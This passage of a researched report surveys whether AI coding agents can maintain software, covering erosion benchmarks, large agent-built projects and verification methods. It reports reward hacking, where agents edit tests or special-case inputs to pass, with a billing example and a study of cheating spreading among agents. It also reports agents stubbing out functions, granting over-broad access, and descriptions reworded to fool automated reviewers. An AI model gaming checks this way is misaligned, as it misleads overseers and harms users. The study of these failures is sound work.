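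Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the agent repeated nearly the same code for each of seven options. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 human-run Python projects.

Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs, but the steps aren't equivalent, because an agent's stage adds a whole feature while a human commit may correct a single line. The difference in the overall level of erosion is more convincing, although most of the human projects were mature and the agents had just built theirs.

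Telling agents to avoid bloated code made their initial code cleaner. With GPT-5.5, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. In most cases, though, the code still got worse from stage to stage, and the agents passed all the tests slightly less often.

Newer models have improved on only some of these measures. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's undated leaderboard, lists GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting with a verbosity of 0.158, which is lower than the human average, and an erosion of 0.559. The model fully solved 16.33% of the stages, with all earlier tests still passing, compared with 14.8% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 did no better than GPT-5.5 by this measure, though both passed the basic tests in more than 70% of stages.

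It is less clear how much messy code hinders an agent. Pan and colleagues measured six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including their size and complexity, and none predicted when working code would make the next task fail. They had only 36 such failures, so they could have missed a moderate effect. They also found that simpler code was associated with more cases in which an agent's own history helped it.

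SWE-CI covers the longest stretches of project history, an average of 233 days and 71 commits for each of its 100 tasks. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a second agent carries them out, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. Most of the 20 models tested broke working code in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two, both Claude Opus models, avoided such regressions in more than half. But each company's newer models always scored higher than its older ones, and the gains were largest for those released in 2026.

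That supports the hope that maintenance will improve, but it doesn't test whether a later model can clean up after an earlier one. In SWE-Maintain, too, every agent continued from its own work. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan a longer comparison. Agents will redo changes that people made before 2021, and the researchers will track technical debt from release to release. They have published the design but no results.

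### Passing tests without doing the work

Much of the argument that agent-maintained code does not decay relies on tests, but an agent can sometimes pass a test without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent may edit the test, tamper with the program that grades its work, or write code that recognises the test's input. Suppose a billing test wrongly expects a charge of £31 for 10 cubic metres of water at £3 each. Correct code returns £30 and fails. An agent could add a line that returns £31 whenever a customer uses exactly 10 cubic metres. The test would then pass, and those customers would be overcharged by £1.

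Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how this behaviour spreads, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish. Many agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted each submission. These results come from separate experiments with GPT-5.6-Luna:

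| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates, because it worked alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a note that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The accepted cheat seems to have both suggested to agents that cheating was allowed and shown them how to do it. When Vaid changed only the label on the same code, agents copied it far more often if it was labeled "accepted". But even a rejected cheat showed them how to pass a test that every honest attempt had failed.

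Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When these networks moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. A fresh agent that took over with only written notes was much less affected.

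The example could last longer in a repository than in a conversation. Later agents read the code that earlier ones left, and its presence in the main version suggests that somebody approved it. Vaid didn't test whether this happens over months of maintenance. If it does, cheating would raise k, because agents would copy the faulty method, and lower r, because a fault that passes its test is hard to find.

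One accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6-Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see one. These results aren't a safe basis for ranking the companies, because in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The rates are also too high to apply to ordinary maintenance. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and none of the agents could pass the faulty test honestly, whereas most real tests can be passed by doing the work.

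## What large agent-written projects have shown

Teams of coding agents have written programs of up to a million lines in periods ranging from a week to five months, and one of these programs now runs inside products with paying customers. These projects show that agents can build and repair large codebases when experts give them strong tests and watch the process. They are much weaker evidence about how well agents can maintain code over years, because the oldest project began only in August 2025.

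The four best-documented cases come from companies that sell coding agents or the models behind them. In three, agents wrote new programs. In the fourth, they rewrote Bun, an already popular tool for running JavaScript programs.

| Project | Size in lines | Time to write | Price of model use | People in charge | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's C compiler | 100,000 | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | One researcher | Benchmark |
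| Cursor's web browser | Over 1 million | About a week for the main run | Not published | One engineer | Research |
| OpenAI's internal product | About 1 million | Five months | Not published | Three engineers, later seven | Hundreds of staff |
| Bun's rewrite | About 1 million added | 11 days, then 14 weeks to a stable release | About $165,000 | Mainly one engineer | Live products since June 2026 |

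### A compiler with a reference to copy

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 agents write one for the language C in early 2026. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 in an endless loop. In each session, it picked a task, claimed it by writing a small file so that no other agent would start it, made the change, and merged it with the others' work. A new session then began with no memory of the last. After nearly 2,000 sessions, the compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three families of processor.

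Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because the agents would solve whatever problem the tests defined, even if it was the wrong one. His most useful aid was GCC, a compiler that people have improved for decades. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same Linux bug, he had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler only the rest. If Linux then worked, the new compiler's files weren't the problem. If it failed, the agents could hand more files back to GCC to narrow down where the fault was. If one file in 1,000 was at fault, halving the candidates each time would find it in about ten rounds.

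Near the end, the agents began to break old features whenever they added new ones. Carlini responded with automatic checks meant to stop commits that broke existing code. He also assigned one agent to merge duplicated code and another to criticise the design. He tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes still often broke old features. He thought the project had nearly reached the limits of what the model could do.

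That is a discouraging result after only two weeks, but the limit depends on the model. The previous version, Opus 4.5, could build a compiler that passed large test suites, but not one that could compile any large real project. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini built the compiler to measure what models can do and planned to let Claude keep changing it for some days afterwards. The project had no customers waiting for the next version, so it can't show how the code would have fared under their demands.

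The project also had help that most software projects lack. The agents had no internet access, but the language they were working with had a published definition, and they had test suites that people had already written and a correct compiler to compare against. A new control program for a waterworks has no existing correct version to check it against.

### A browser that didn't always compile

Cursor's experiment was ten times the size and much messier. In January 2026, Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had worked for close to a week on a new web browser, in a project that used trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Some agents planned and divided the work, and others carried out the tasks. Once a run had started, people could stop it but not steer it. Lin worked on the instructions and the harness, changing them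 between runs.

Outsiders soon tried the published code. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026), published under a pseudonym, reports getting 34 errors instead of a working program and finding no commit among the latest 100 that compiled cleanly. Cursor's chief executive had said only that the browser "kind of works", Fortune reported.

Lin later explained in *Towards self-driving codebases* that this was partly deliberate. When he required every commit to be correct, one small mistake could hold up the whole system while many agents tried to fix it. So he let them leave small errors for others to repair, and found that the error rate stayed low and steady. A low error rate is compatible with the failed builds, because if agents commit about 1,000 changes an hour, something may nearly always be broken, even if each fault lasts only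 minutes.

But a compiler detects this kind of error and would miss a wrong chlorine limit, so a steady rate of compiler errors is poor evidence that the rate of hidden faults is also steady.

In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin demonstrated the browser loading Wikipedia and CNN. It was slow and ran without JavaScript, which an agent had switched off because other agents hadn't finished that part. Lin said he never meant the browser for real use. His first simple version had a structure that could not grow into a full browser, which he blamed on his own specification. In a later run, the agents badly broke the code by splitting it into many self-contained parts, then got it working again within a few days. This is evidence that agents can repair badly broken code, although they didn't have to keep the software running for users while they did it.

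The browser's size is not a measure of success. Another engineer, working with a single agent, took three days to build what Willison called "a very solid basic renderer" in 20,000 lines of code. A renderer is only the part of a browser that draws pages, so the two programs aren't equivalent, but a codebase one-fiftieth the size is much easier to maintain.

Lin also describes an experiment closer to ordinary maintenance. Agents spent more than three weeks replacing the user-interface framework in Cursor's own product, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the company's automated tests but still needed careful review at the time of the report.

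### Five months at OpenAI

OpenAI's engineers worked with their agents' code for longer. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes an internal product that the team began in late August 2025 under a rule that people would write no code. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* identifies it as an agent for analysing data. By February 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's staff had used it and a few outsiders were testing an early version. Lopopolo estimates that building it took a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand.

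The agents submitted their work as pull requests, sets of changes proposed for the main version of the code. About 1,500 were merged, or roughly 670 lines each if the million lines are spread evenly. At the reported 3.5 requests per engineer per day, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,300 lines a day to check everything. The engineers didn't try to do this. People could review the changes but didn't have to, and other agents did most of the reviewing.

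The code did start to get worse. Agents copied whatever patterns they found in the repository, including bad ones, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". The cleanup took too much time and still couldn't keep pace, so they wrote their preferences down as rules, such as using one shared function instead of writing a new version each time. Agents now search the code regularly for violations and propose small repairs, most of which a person can approve in under a minute.

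The engineers also divided the program into fixed layers, and a stricter check automatically rejects any change that makes one layer depend on another in the wrong direction. They recorded decisions from chats and people's memories in documents stored beside the code, because agents can use only what they can read. One agent looks for documents that no longer match the program. The engineers wrote down their reasons while they still remembered them, which partly answers Naur's fear that a program dies when its authors' understanding of it is lost.

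In the simple fault model, the agents' copying raised the rate at which faults multiply, and the clean-up raised the rate of repair. The team evidently kept the repair rate high enough for five months, but the margin is hard to judge because Lopopolo gives no count of faults, failed releases or reversed changes. He says the team doesn't yet know whether such a codebase will stay coherent over years. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, argues that rules and tools like these can capture only part of an experienced developer's judgement, and should direct people's attention to where it matters most instead of trying to do without it.

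### Rewriting software that people already used

Bun is the closest of the four to infrastructure, because other companies' products depended on it before agents began working on it. It has more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, partly because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on it.

Bun had a history of crashes and memory leaks, in which a program holds on to memory it no longer needs. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. On 5 May 2026 he wrote that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", according to heise's *AI Porting*, but he merged the Rust code nine days later.

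*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun from Zig to Rust. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. After that, up to 64 agents worked at once. For each change, one agent wrote the code and two others looked for faults in it without seeing the writer's reasoning. When something went wrong, Sumner corrected the instructions rather than the code. For example, when agents told to get everything to compile replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

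The existing tests made this possible. They were written in a language that Bun runs, so they worked on both the old and new versions. On Linux there were 60,624 tests with about 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the rewrite only after every test passed on six combinations of operating system and processor, and he confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped any.

The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Bun's assertions, statements that check an assumption, always run the code inside them in Zig. The agents translated some of them into a Rust form that is left out of the released program, along with the code inside it. One of these contained a step needed to refresh a web page when a developer edits it, so the feature worked in the developers' test build but broke for some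 users of the released version.

Another regression came from a forgotten task, like some of the security flaws in the study by Deng and colleagues. An agent used 64 as a temporary value where the original had 2,048, and left a note to replace it later. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Bun crashed when real projects hit the new limit, although the code had passed more than a million checks.

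### Eleven days to write, fourteen weeks to release

Bun's users waited much longer for a stable version than the 11 days people quote. It came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge, according to *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026). Sumner had announced it for 7 July and then repeatedly postponed it, as Piirainen documents with some exasperation in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*.

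Meanwhile, the backlog of proposed changes grew. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open pull requests from the project's bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. In August, Piirainen found more than 5,000 open requests in total. The bot had made 15,800 commits in a month, compared with 790 under Sumner's name. Sumner wrote that most pull requests now came from "Claude prompting Claude".

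An open pull request is a proposed change and doesn't necessarily indicate a fault, and many of these may have been duplicates or minor improvements. Repair work also doesn't explain the whole delay, since the release added many new features and fixed more than 2,900 issues. But the figures suggest that deciding which changes to accept had become slower than writing the code. An organisation planning a similar rewrite should allow for the 14 weeks as well as the 11 days. The $165,000 is also incomplete, since it covers only the models, at list prices, up to the merge. Lockwood notes that it seems to leave out the machines that ran the tests.

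Since then the rewrite has held up fairly well. Claude Code has used it since 17 June, and Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy. Prisma, which hosts applications for developers, tested it on a memory leak that had affected the old version. The old version used more than 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 rounds, while the new one stayed near 118 megabytes through 4,096 rounds. Allam (2026), in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, reports that Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for paying customers, offered them the new version from the end of October.

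Sumner's release notes list 202 fixed issues in September (*Bun v1.4.1*) and 166 in October (*Bun v1.4.3*). These totals can include old bugs and feature requests as well as faults from the rewrite, so they don't show whether quality is rising or falling. Piirainen doubts that the rewrite achieved its purpose, because parts of the new code switch off Rust's memory protection. Sumner puts those parts at about 27,000 of 780,000 lines, many of them unavoidable connections to older components. Prisma's result suggests that users still gained something from the rewrite.

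The new code has much the same structure as the old, so it kept the old code's weaknesses. Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, is scathing about Bun's code quality in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), though he has a stake in the argument because Bun abandoned his language. Keeping the structure also kept the team's knowledge of the code useful. Sumner, who wrote the first version of Bun himself, could read the Zig and the Rust side by side and recognise what each part was for, which very few owners of old software could do.

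### Ordinary repositories

None of these teams was typical. The best-known early evidence on ordinary open-source projects is a 2025 study in which He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined repositories that adopted Cursor. They measured how each repository changed after adoption and subtracted the change over the same months in similar repositories that had not adopted it. This method, called difference in differences, removes trends that affected both groups, such as a general rise in activity.

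In the first month, adopters added roughly three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the increase had faded after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 40%, and both stayed high. He et al. found that the accumulated warnings and complexity helped explain why the work slowed again.

More code tends to contain more warnings, so these figures don't prove that each line got worse. A team may also adopt a new tool just as it starts an ambitious phase, which the comparison group would not share. The study covers the tools of 2024 and early 2025, which were far weaker than today's agents, so it is more useful as a record of that period than as an estimate for 2026. Still, OpenAI's engineers also got a burst of speed followed by messy code, and they kept going because they spent a good part of their time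 building systems to clean it up.

### Why the labs can work this way

AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, which shows that expert organisations can build commercial software this way and keep it running. It doesn't prove that generated code is ready for every use, as people sometimes claim, and the share of lines written by AI doesn't measure who made the decisions. In OpenAI's project, agents wrote a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools, while engineers chose the goals and designed the rules.

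The conditions in which agents wrote the code matter more than the share they wrote. Carlini, Lin, Lopopolo and Sumner are all specialists who could tell when an agent had gone wrong, and each built an elaborate harness to catch its mistakes. Sumner also had an unreleased model and more than a million existing checks, neither of which the clinic manager has for her booking system. She can't copy his method just by asking a second agent to review the first, because his reviewers followed a guide he had helped to write and were backed by tests that did not depend on them.

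Mistakes also do less damage at a software company than at a water utility. Lopopolo's team accepted changes with few required checks, on the principle that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that this would be irresponsible where changes come slowly. An internal data tool that fails can be working again within hours. A water utility can't undo the harm from a faulty dosing program by correcting the code, and it may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install the correction.

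Carlini, whose job used to be breaking into companies' software to test its security, writes that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. Although he thoroughly enjoyed the project, he worries about programmers releasing software that they have never personally verified.

### Old code with few tests

Much of the code behind essential services is older than any of these projects and has fewer tests. A lot of it is in COBOL, a language from 1959 that banks, insurers and governments still use for accounts and payments. Operators want help with it because the programmers who know these systems are retiring. Lattner concludes in his review of the compiler that translating and rewriting software is becoming work for AI. The Bun project supports this conclusion, but only for the translation itself.

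It is hard to know whether the translation is right. Suppose a water company's COBOL program calculates a charge of £41.876. Unless the programmer specified rounding, COBOL drops the extra digit and bills £41.87. A new version that rounds to the nearest penny would bill £41.88. Both programs look correct, as both versions of Bun's assertion did, but about half of all such bills would differ by a penny. Sumner's tests might have caught that kind of difference, but the water company may have no tests, and its staff may not know whether dropping the digit was an oversight or a rule that a regulator once approved.

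The old program can serve as the reference for the new one, as GCC did for Carlini. The company could feed last year's meter readings into both versions and compare every bill, which would expose the penny error at once. But this test would miss a mistake in the drought tariff if there was no drought last year. For a program that controls pumps, the old records may be too sparse to reconstruct what it did between readings.

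Some organisations have given AI a smaller role. The bank Morgan Stanley told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that its in-house tool had turned nine million lines of old code into plain-English specifications, which its developers could use to write modern versions. The bank estimated that this had saved 280,000 hours, but that figure does not measure faults. Still, the approach addresses the most serious gap in old systems by producing a description that people can correct before anybody replaces the code.

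Bun's rewrite is the most relevant of the four large projects to old infrastructure, but only for programs that have readable source code, extensive tests and someone who still understands them. A utility whose billing program lacks all three would have to supply them first, and that work could easily take longer than the rewrite. OpenAI's methods suit a new system whose owners can record the reasons for their decisions from the start. The compiler and the browser are the least relevant because both followed detailed public standards and neither had to keep a service running.

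## Checks that could make generated code fit for critical use

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs used to take specialists years for a single program. Models are much less reliable at deciding what to prove. Simpler checks also depend on that kind of decision, because each finds only the kinds of fault somebody thought to look for.

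The checks below are ordered roughly from the weakest evidence about a program to the strongest. Limits outside the code are an exception because they reduce the harm a faulty program can do but don't show whether it is faulty.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses | Can a non-expert use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scanning | Code and a list of known bad patterns | Warnings | Missing rules, and faults that no pattern describes | Yes, but may not understand the warnings |
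| Independent tests | A running program and cases with known answers | A pass or fail for each case | Every case nobody tried | Yes, for work they know well |
| AI auditing | Code, and sometimes a running copy | Suspected faults | An unknown share of faults | Yes, but can't tell real faults from false alarms |
| Limits outside the code | A decision about what the program must never do | Less possible harm | Any harm within the limits | Only if a platform or an engineer sets them up |
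| Expert review | Code, requirements and knowledge of the system | A reasoned judgement | Whatever the reviewer overlooks | No |
| Formal verification | Code, or a model of it, and a specification | A proof, or the point where the proof fails | Anything outside the specification or the model | Not without help |

### Automatic scanning

A scanner works quickly, gives the same answer each time and can block a release automatically. Marketing staff at the consultancy Thoughtworks needed that kind of protection when they vibe-coded a video-making tool. In *The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, Moss and colleagues, 2026), the engineers who took over the project report that the AI recommended making the tool's file storage public. When they objected, it replied that every company does this. It also gave one of the tool's accounts access to databases the task didn't require. People caught both mistakes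 by asking questions.

Koul and colleagues now load written security rules into every session, but they warn that an agent can ignore or misinterpret them. They recommend automatic checks that stop unsafe code before release. A scanner can enforce a ban on public storage because the setting is visible in the project's files, but it can't determine whether a clinic's receptionist should see the reason for a patient's visit.

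Scanners are also a poor way to compare the quality of two programs. In *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Amazon Web Services and the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO took 822 functions from AUMOVIO's production code, had language models write them again, and ran a simple pattern checker on both versions. The table gives the average number of rule violations per function, with the best and worst of five model set-ups for each set of rules.

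| Rules | Engineers' code | Best generated code | Worst generated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, coding | 2.45 | 1.22 | 1.80 |
| C, architecture | 2.20 | 0.54 | 1.84 |
| C++, coding | 0.84 | 1.25 | 2.88 |
| C++, architecture | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

In C, even the worst set-up produced code that scored better than engineers' code AUMOVIO had already shipped, mostly because of defensive checks. A C function often receives a pointer, the address of some data, and using an empty pointer can crash the program. The models checked for empty pointers everywhere. Engineers often left the check out because another part of the program had already made it, but the checker examined one function at a time and counted each omission as a violation. However, repeating the checks takes up memory and makes it harder to calculate how long a program will need to respond.

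The models were also given the rules in their instructions, so the comparison partly measures how well the models followed a list. In C++, where the rules depend more on AUMOVIO's own conventions, the engineers' code had the fewest rule violations. Zinovyeva and colleagues did not compile the generated functions or test whether they worked.

A manager who saw only the C scores might replace good code with worse code. An agent that edits until the warnings stop could also lower its score without making the code safer. A scanner is therefore most useful for blocking a short list of definite mistakes, and few warnings are weak evidence of quality.

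### Independent tests

A test is independent if its author bases it on what the software should do, without copying the code's assumptions. A user who knows the job can often supply the right answers. For example, a foreman could work out one scaffold case by hand.

The hard part of testing is choosing the cases. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The database still passed its tests. Apparently none of them restarted it and requested an old record, which would have exposed the fault immediately.

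*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much good test suites miss. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix 500 real problems in Python projects, and 85.0% of its fixes passed every hidden test. AI auditors then looked for inputs on which a fix behaved differently from the developers' own. They found such inputs for nearly a third of the fixes that had passed, which lowered the success rate to 58.2% of the 500 problems. Some of these differences may be harmless, since a developer's solution isn't always the only acceptable one. Even so, the tests came from established projects, and a new vibe-coded application would usually have weaker ones.

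### AI auditing

An AI auditor reads code for faults and may try to exploit them. It is especially attractive for infrastructure because it can examine old programs that no person has time to read. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, got 16 sets of fixes for one of Anthropic's own products from a couple of short prompts. Anthropic's work on the 123 libraries also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

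Finding many faults doesn't show how many remain. If similar models write and audit the code, they may miss the same defect, as GPT-5.5 did when it misread a sensor in both a program and its checks. In a 2026 study by Mitropoulos and others, cited by Zinovyeva and colleagues, the description of a change also swayed automated security reviewers. An attacker with a copy of the review system could keep rewording the description until the change passed, and this worked in every case the study tested.

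Attackers can run the same searches for flaws. They need only one exploitable flaw, while defenders have to find it, fix it and install the fix on every affected machine. Defenders have some advantages, including access to the source code and sometimes to models that the public can't use. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*, suppliers were able to search their own products with some of the strongest bug-finding models before those models became public. This early access helps only if the fixes reach users before attackers find the same flaws.

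### The patch wave

In May 2026, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's NCSC, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as AI exposes flaws that have built up over decades. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* quotes his warning that "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" are more likely to find and exploit flaws at scale when they use AI.

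The NCSC advises organisations to start with systems that outsiders can reach and to install updates automatically where possible. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* describes this as "update by default", with exceptions for safety-critical systems. The exceptions are necessary because a bad update to a plant's controller can be as dangerous as the flaw it fixes, but they also leave the most dangerous equipment exposed for longest.

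An article from RSA Conference, which runs security events, explains why fixes reach hospitals and utilities slowly. The maintainers of a component release a corrected version, the equipment supplier builds it into a product and repeats the safety tests, and the operator then waits for a maintenance window. In one of the article's examples, the maintainers of libIEC61850, a library for communication in electrical substations, took 76 days to release a version containing a fix that was already public. During that time, anyone who understood the significance of the fix could have used it to work out the flaw, although there are no reports that anyone did.

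If a plant stops for maintenance every six months, a patch that has been released and tested waits another three months on average to be installed. If ten relevant patches arrive each month, engineers have to check 60 at once and find out whether they work together. Infosecurity Magazine reports that US officials were considering cutting the patching deadline for federal agencies from an average of three weeks to three days. Few plants could meet such a deadline without stopping work.

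The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that industrial systems can run unchanged for decades, so patching can't keep pace with the flaws AI finds. Some systems have no supplier left to write a patch. Vibe coding may create more software with no one to patch it. If researchers find a flaw in a component of the clinic's booking system, its developers can publish a fix, but the manager may not know that her application contains that component.

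### Limits outside the generated code

An operator who can't patch a program can still restrict what it can do. Jha and colleagues conclude from 142 studies that most proposed defences for vibe coding rely on a model's judgement, and they call for enforceable limits on agents' authority. The NCSC's proposals for fixed rules and protective hosting follow the same principle.

**Permissions** control what a program or agent may read and change. A reporting tool with read-only access can display the wrong number but can't delete the records. The cloud account in the Thoughtworks project could have blocked public storage, so the AI's bad advice would have had no effect.

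**Isolation** keeps a program away from systems it doesn't need. A hospital can run a vibe-coded bed list on a network with no route to its drug pumps. Isolation is getting harder to maintain as industrial plants become more connected. UK NCSC (2026) guidance, written with agencies from several other countries, explains how to make those connections securely.

**Hardware interlocks** are physical devices that prevent a dangerous action whatever the program commands. Suppose a waterworks treats 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour and adds 0.5 grams of chlorine to each, so it needs 500 grams an hour. The dosing pump can deliver at most 1,500 grams an hour. If a faulty program runs the pump at full speed, the water will contain 1.5 grams per cubic metre, which is three times the intended dose but well below the World Health Organization's guideline value of 5.

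At night, the flow falls to 200 cubic metres an hour. The same fault then produces 1,500 ÷ 200 = 7.5 grams per cubic metre, which is above the guideline. An engineer could add a switch that cuts the pump's power whenever the flow drops below 400 cubic metres an hour. The highest possible dose would then be 1,500 ÷ 400 = 3.75 grams per cubic metre, whatever the program did.

But the water would get no chlorine at night, which could be more dangerous than too much. The waterworks would need a smaller pump for low flows. An interlock is therefore only as good as its designer's understanding of the plant, though it is much easier to check than a large program. It also has to be separate from the generated program, because if the program could switch it off, the protection would depend on the program again.

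### Expert review

The main advantage of expert review over automated scanning is that experts can notice what the code leaves out. A reviewer who knows the waterworks can ask what happens at night even if the code has no instructions for it. But reviewers get tired, and large programs take a long time to read.

Zinovyeva and colleagues tried to help reviewers by giving engineers a checking tool they could run at any time, instead of letting the coding agent decide when to run it. Nine AUMOVIO engineers used the assistant on real projects for two weeks, and some also ran the checks on human-written code. Five said that generated code followed the rules most of the time, and one said it always did. The engineers' caution seems sensible given the misleading scores for C, but the pilot was small and recorded only what they said.

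Formal verification can reduce how much an expert has to read. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes a program that people and Claude Code wrote together in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. The checker also checks whether a change has broken any proven property. Reviewers still have to decide whether the theorems express what they meant, but a theorem can be much shorter than the program and its proof. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a similar division of work, in which Claude Code verified more than thirty published algorithms while a person reviewed what it was trying to prove and redirected it when necessary.

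### How formal verification works in FORGE

Suppose a controller must switch a pump off whenever the tank is at least 90% full. If one sensor reports 1,001 possible levels, a computer can test them all, but ten such sensors have about 10³⁰ combinations, which is too many to test. A proof can still cover every combination because it follows from the program's logic, not from running the program on each one.

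Most programmers don't know how to write such proofs. FORGE, which Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) published in June, tries to hide the mathematics from them. A developer supplies numbered requirements, and Claude Opus 4.8 writes a program in a restricted form of Java. FORGE converts the Java into a model of the program's operating modes and the conditions for moving between them. From the Java and this model, it produces inputs for three verifiers:

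- Dafny checks whether each change of mode does what it promises.
- FDR4 searches the model for deadlocks, in which the program can no longer respond to anything, and for endless internal loops.
- Isabelle proves that every mode has a way to continue and that stated conditions always hold.

If a verifier rejects the program, FORGE traces the problem to the relevant Java lines and turns it into a correction prompt. The agent then edits the program, and the process repeats until all three verifiers accept it. In the program for a robot that searches for gas leaks, for example, the final operating mode was empty. Dafny and FDR4 accepted it, but Isabelle found no action that the program could take in that mode. FORGE then prompted the agent to add a step that kept the robot idle.

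The researchers tested FORGE on a ground robot, the gas-leak robot and the safety controller of an underwater vehicle. The programs were 221 to 618 lines long. All 15 runs passed the three verifiers in two or three rounds, while none of 30 single attempts passed. When the researchers hid the verifiers' results and let the agent fix only compilation and conversion errors, all 15 programs failed at least one verifier.

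The score of 0 out of 30 is weaker evidence against the generated code than it seems. Eleven of the programs didn't compile, and ten others, all for the ground robot, contained a name that clashed with a word reserved by the verification tools, which wouldn't necessarily make a robot unsafe. The experiment with hidden results is better evidence that the verifiers help, because those programs had compiled and gone through the conversion.

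FORGE also has to guard against empty proofs. In early versions, the verifier sometimes had to prove only that "true" is true, which always succeeds. The final version rejects such statements automatically.

Specialists did much of the work that a non-expert couldn't do. They wrote between 23 and 81 requirements for each program, partly because the published descriptions were too imprecise. FORGE checks that some piece of code is marked as implementing each requirement, but this check doesn't show whether the code does so correctly.

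The behavioural proofs also apply to the extracted model. If the conversion turned "above 90" into "90 or above", the verifiers would prove something about a slightly different program. Wei and colleagues have not proved that the conversion preserves the program's meaning, and they describe the results as evidence for an engineer to review, not as a certification. A waterworks would also need a different version of FORGE, because waterworks controllers rarely run Java.

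### Proofs about much larger programs

AI has improved so quickly at proving code correct since early 2026 that older benchmark scores are a poor guide to its ability. Wei and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models solved about 1 of 161 verification problems from start to finish. In February, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, noted in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that AI could build a large C compiler but not yet prove it correct. By May, Claude Code had written another compiler, Axon, entirely in Lean, along with proofs of correctness. Axon's developer still used tests and audits, according to *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026).

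*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on writing both code and proofs for 43 software projects. In August, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting proved 87.3% of the individual requirements but completed only 27 projects. The unproved requirements matter most in critical software, because the program may break any of them. Agents had the most trouble proving that an output accounted for every relevant input. A hospital would want that proof for a list of patients awaiting test results, to know that no one had been left out.

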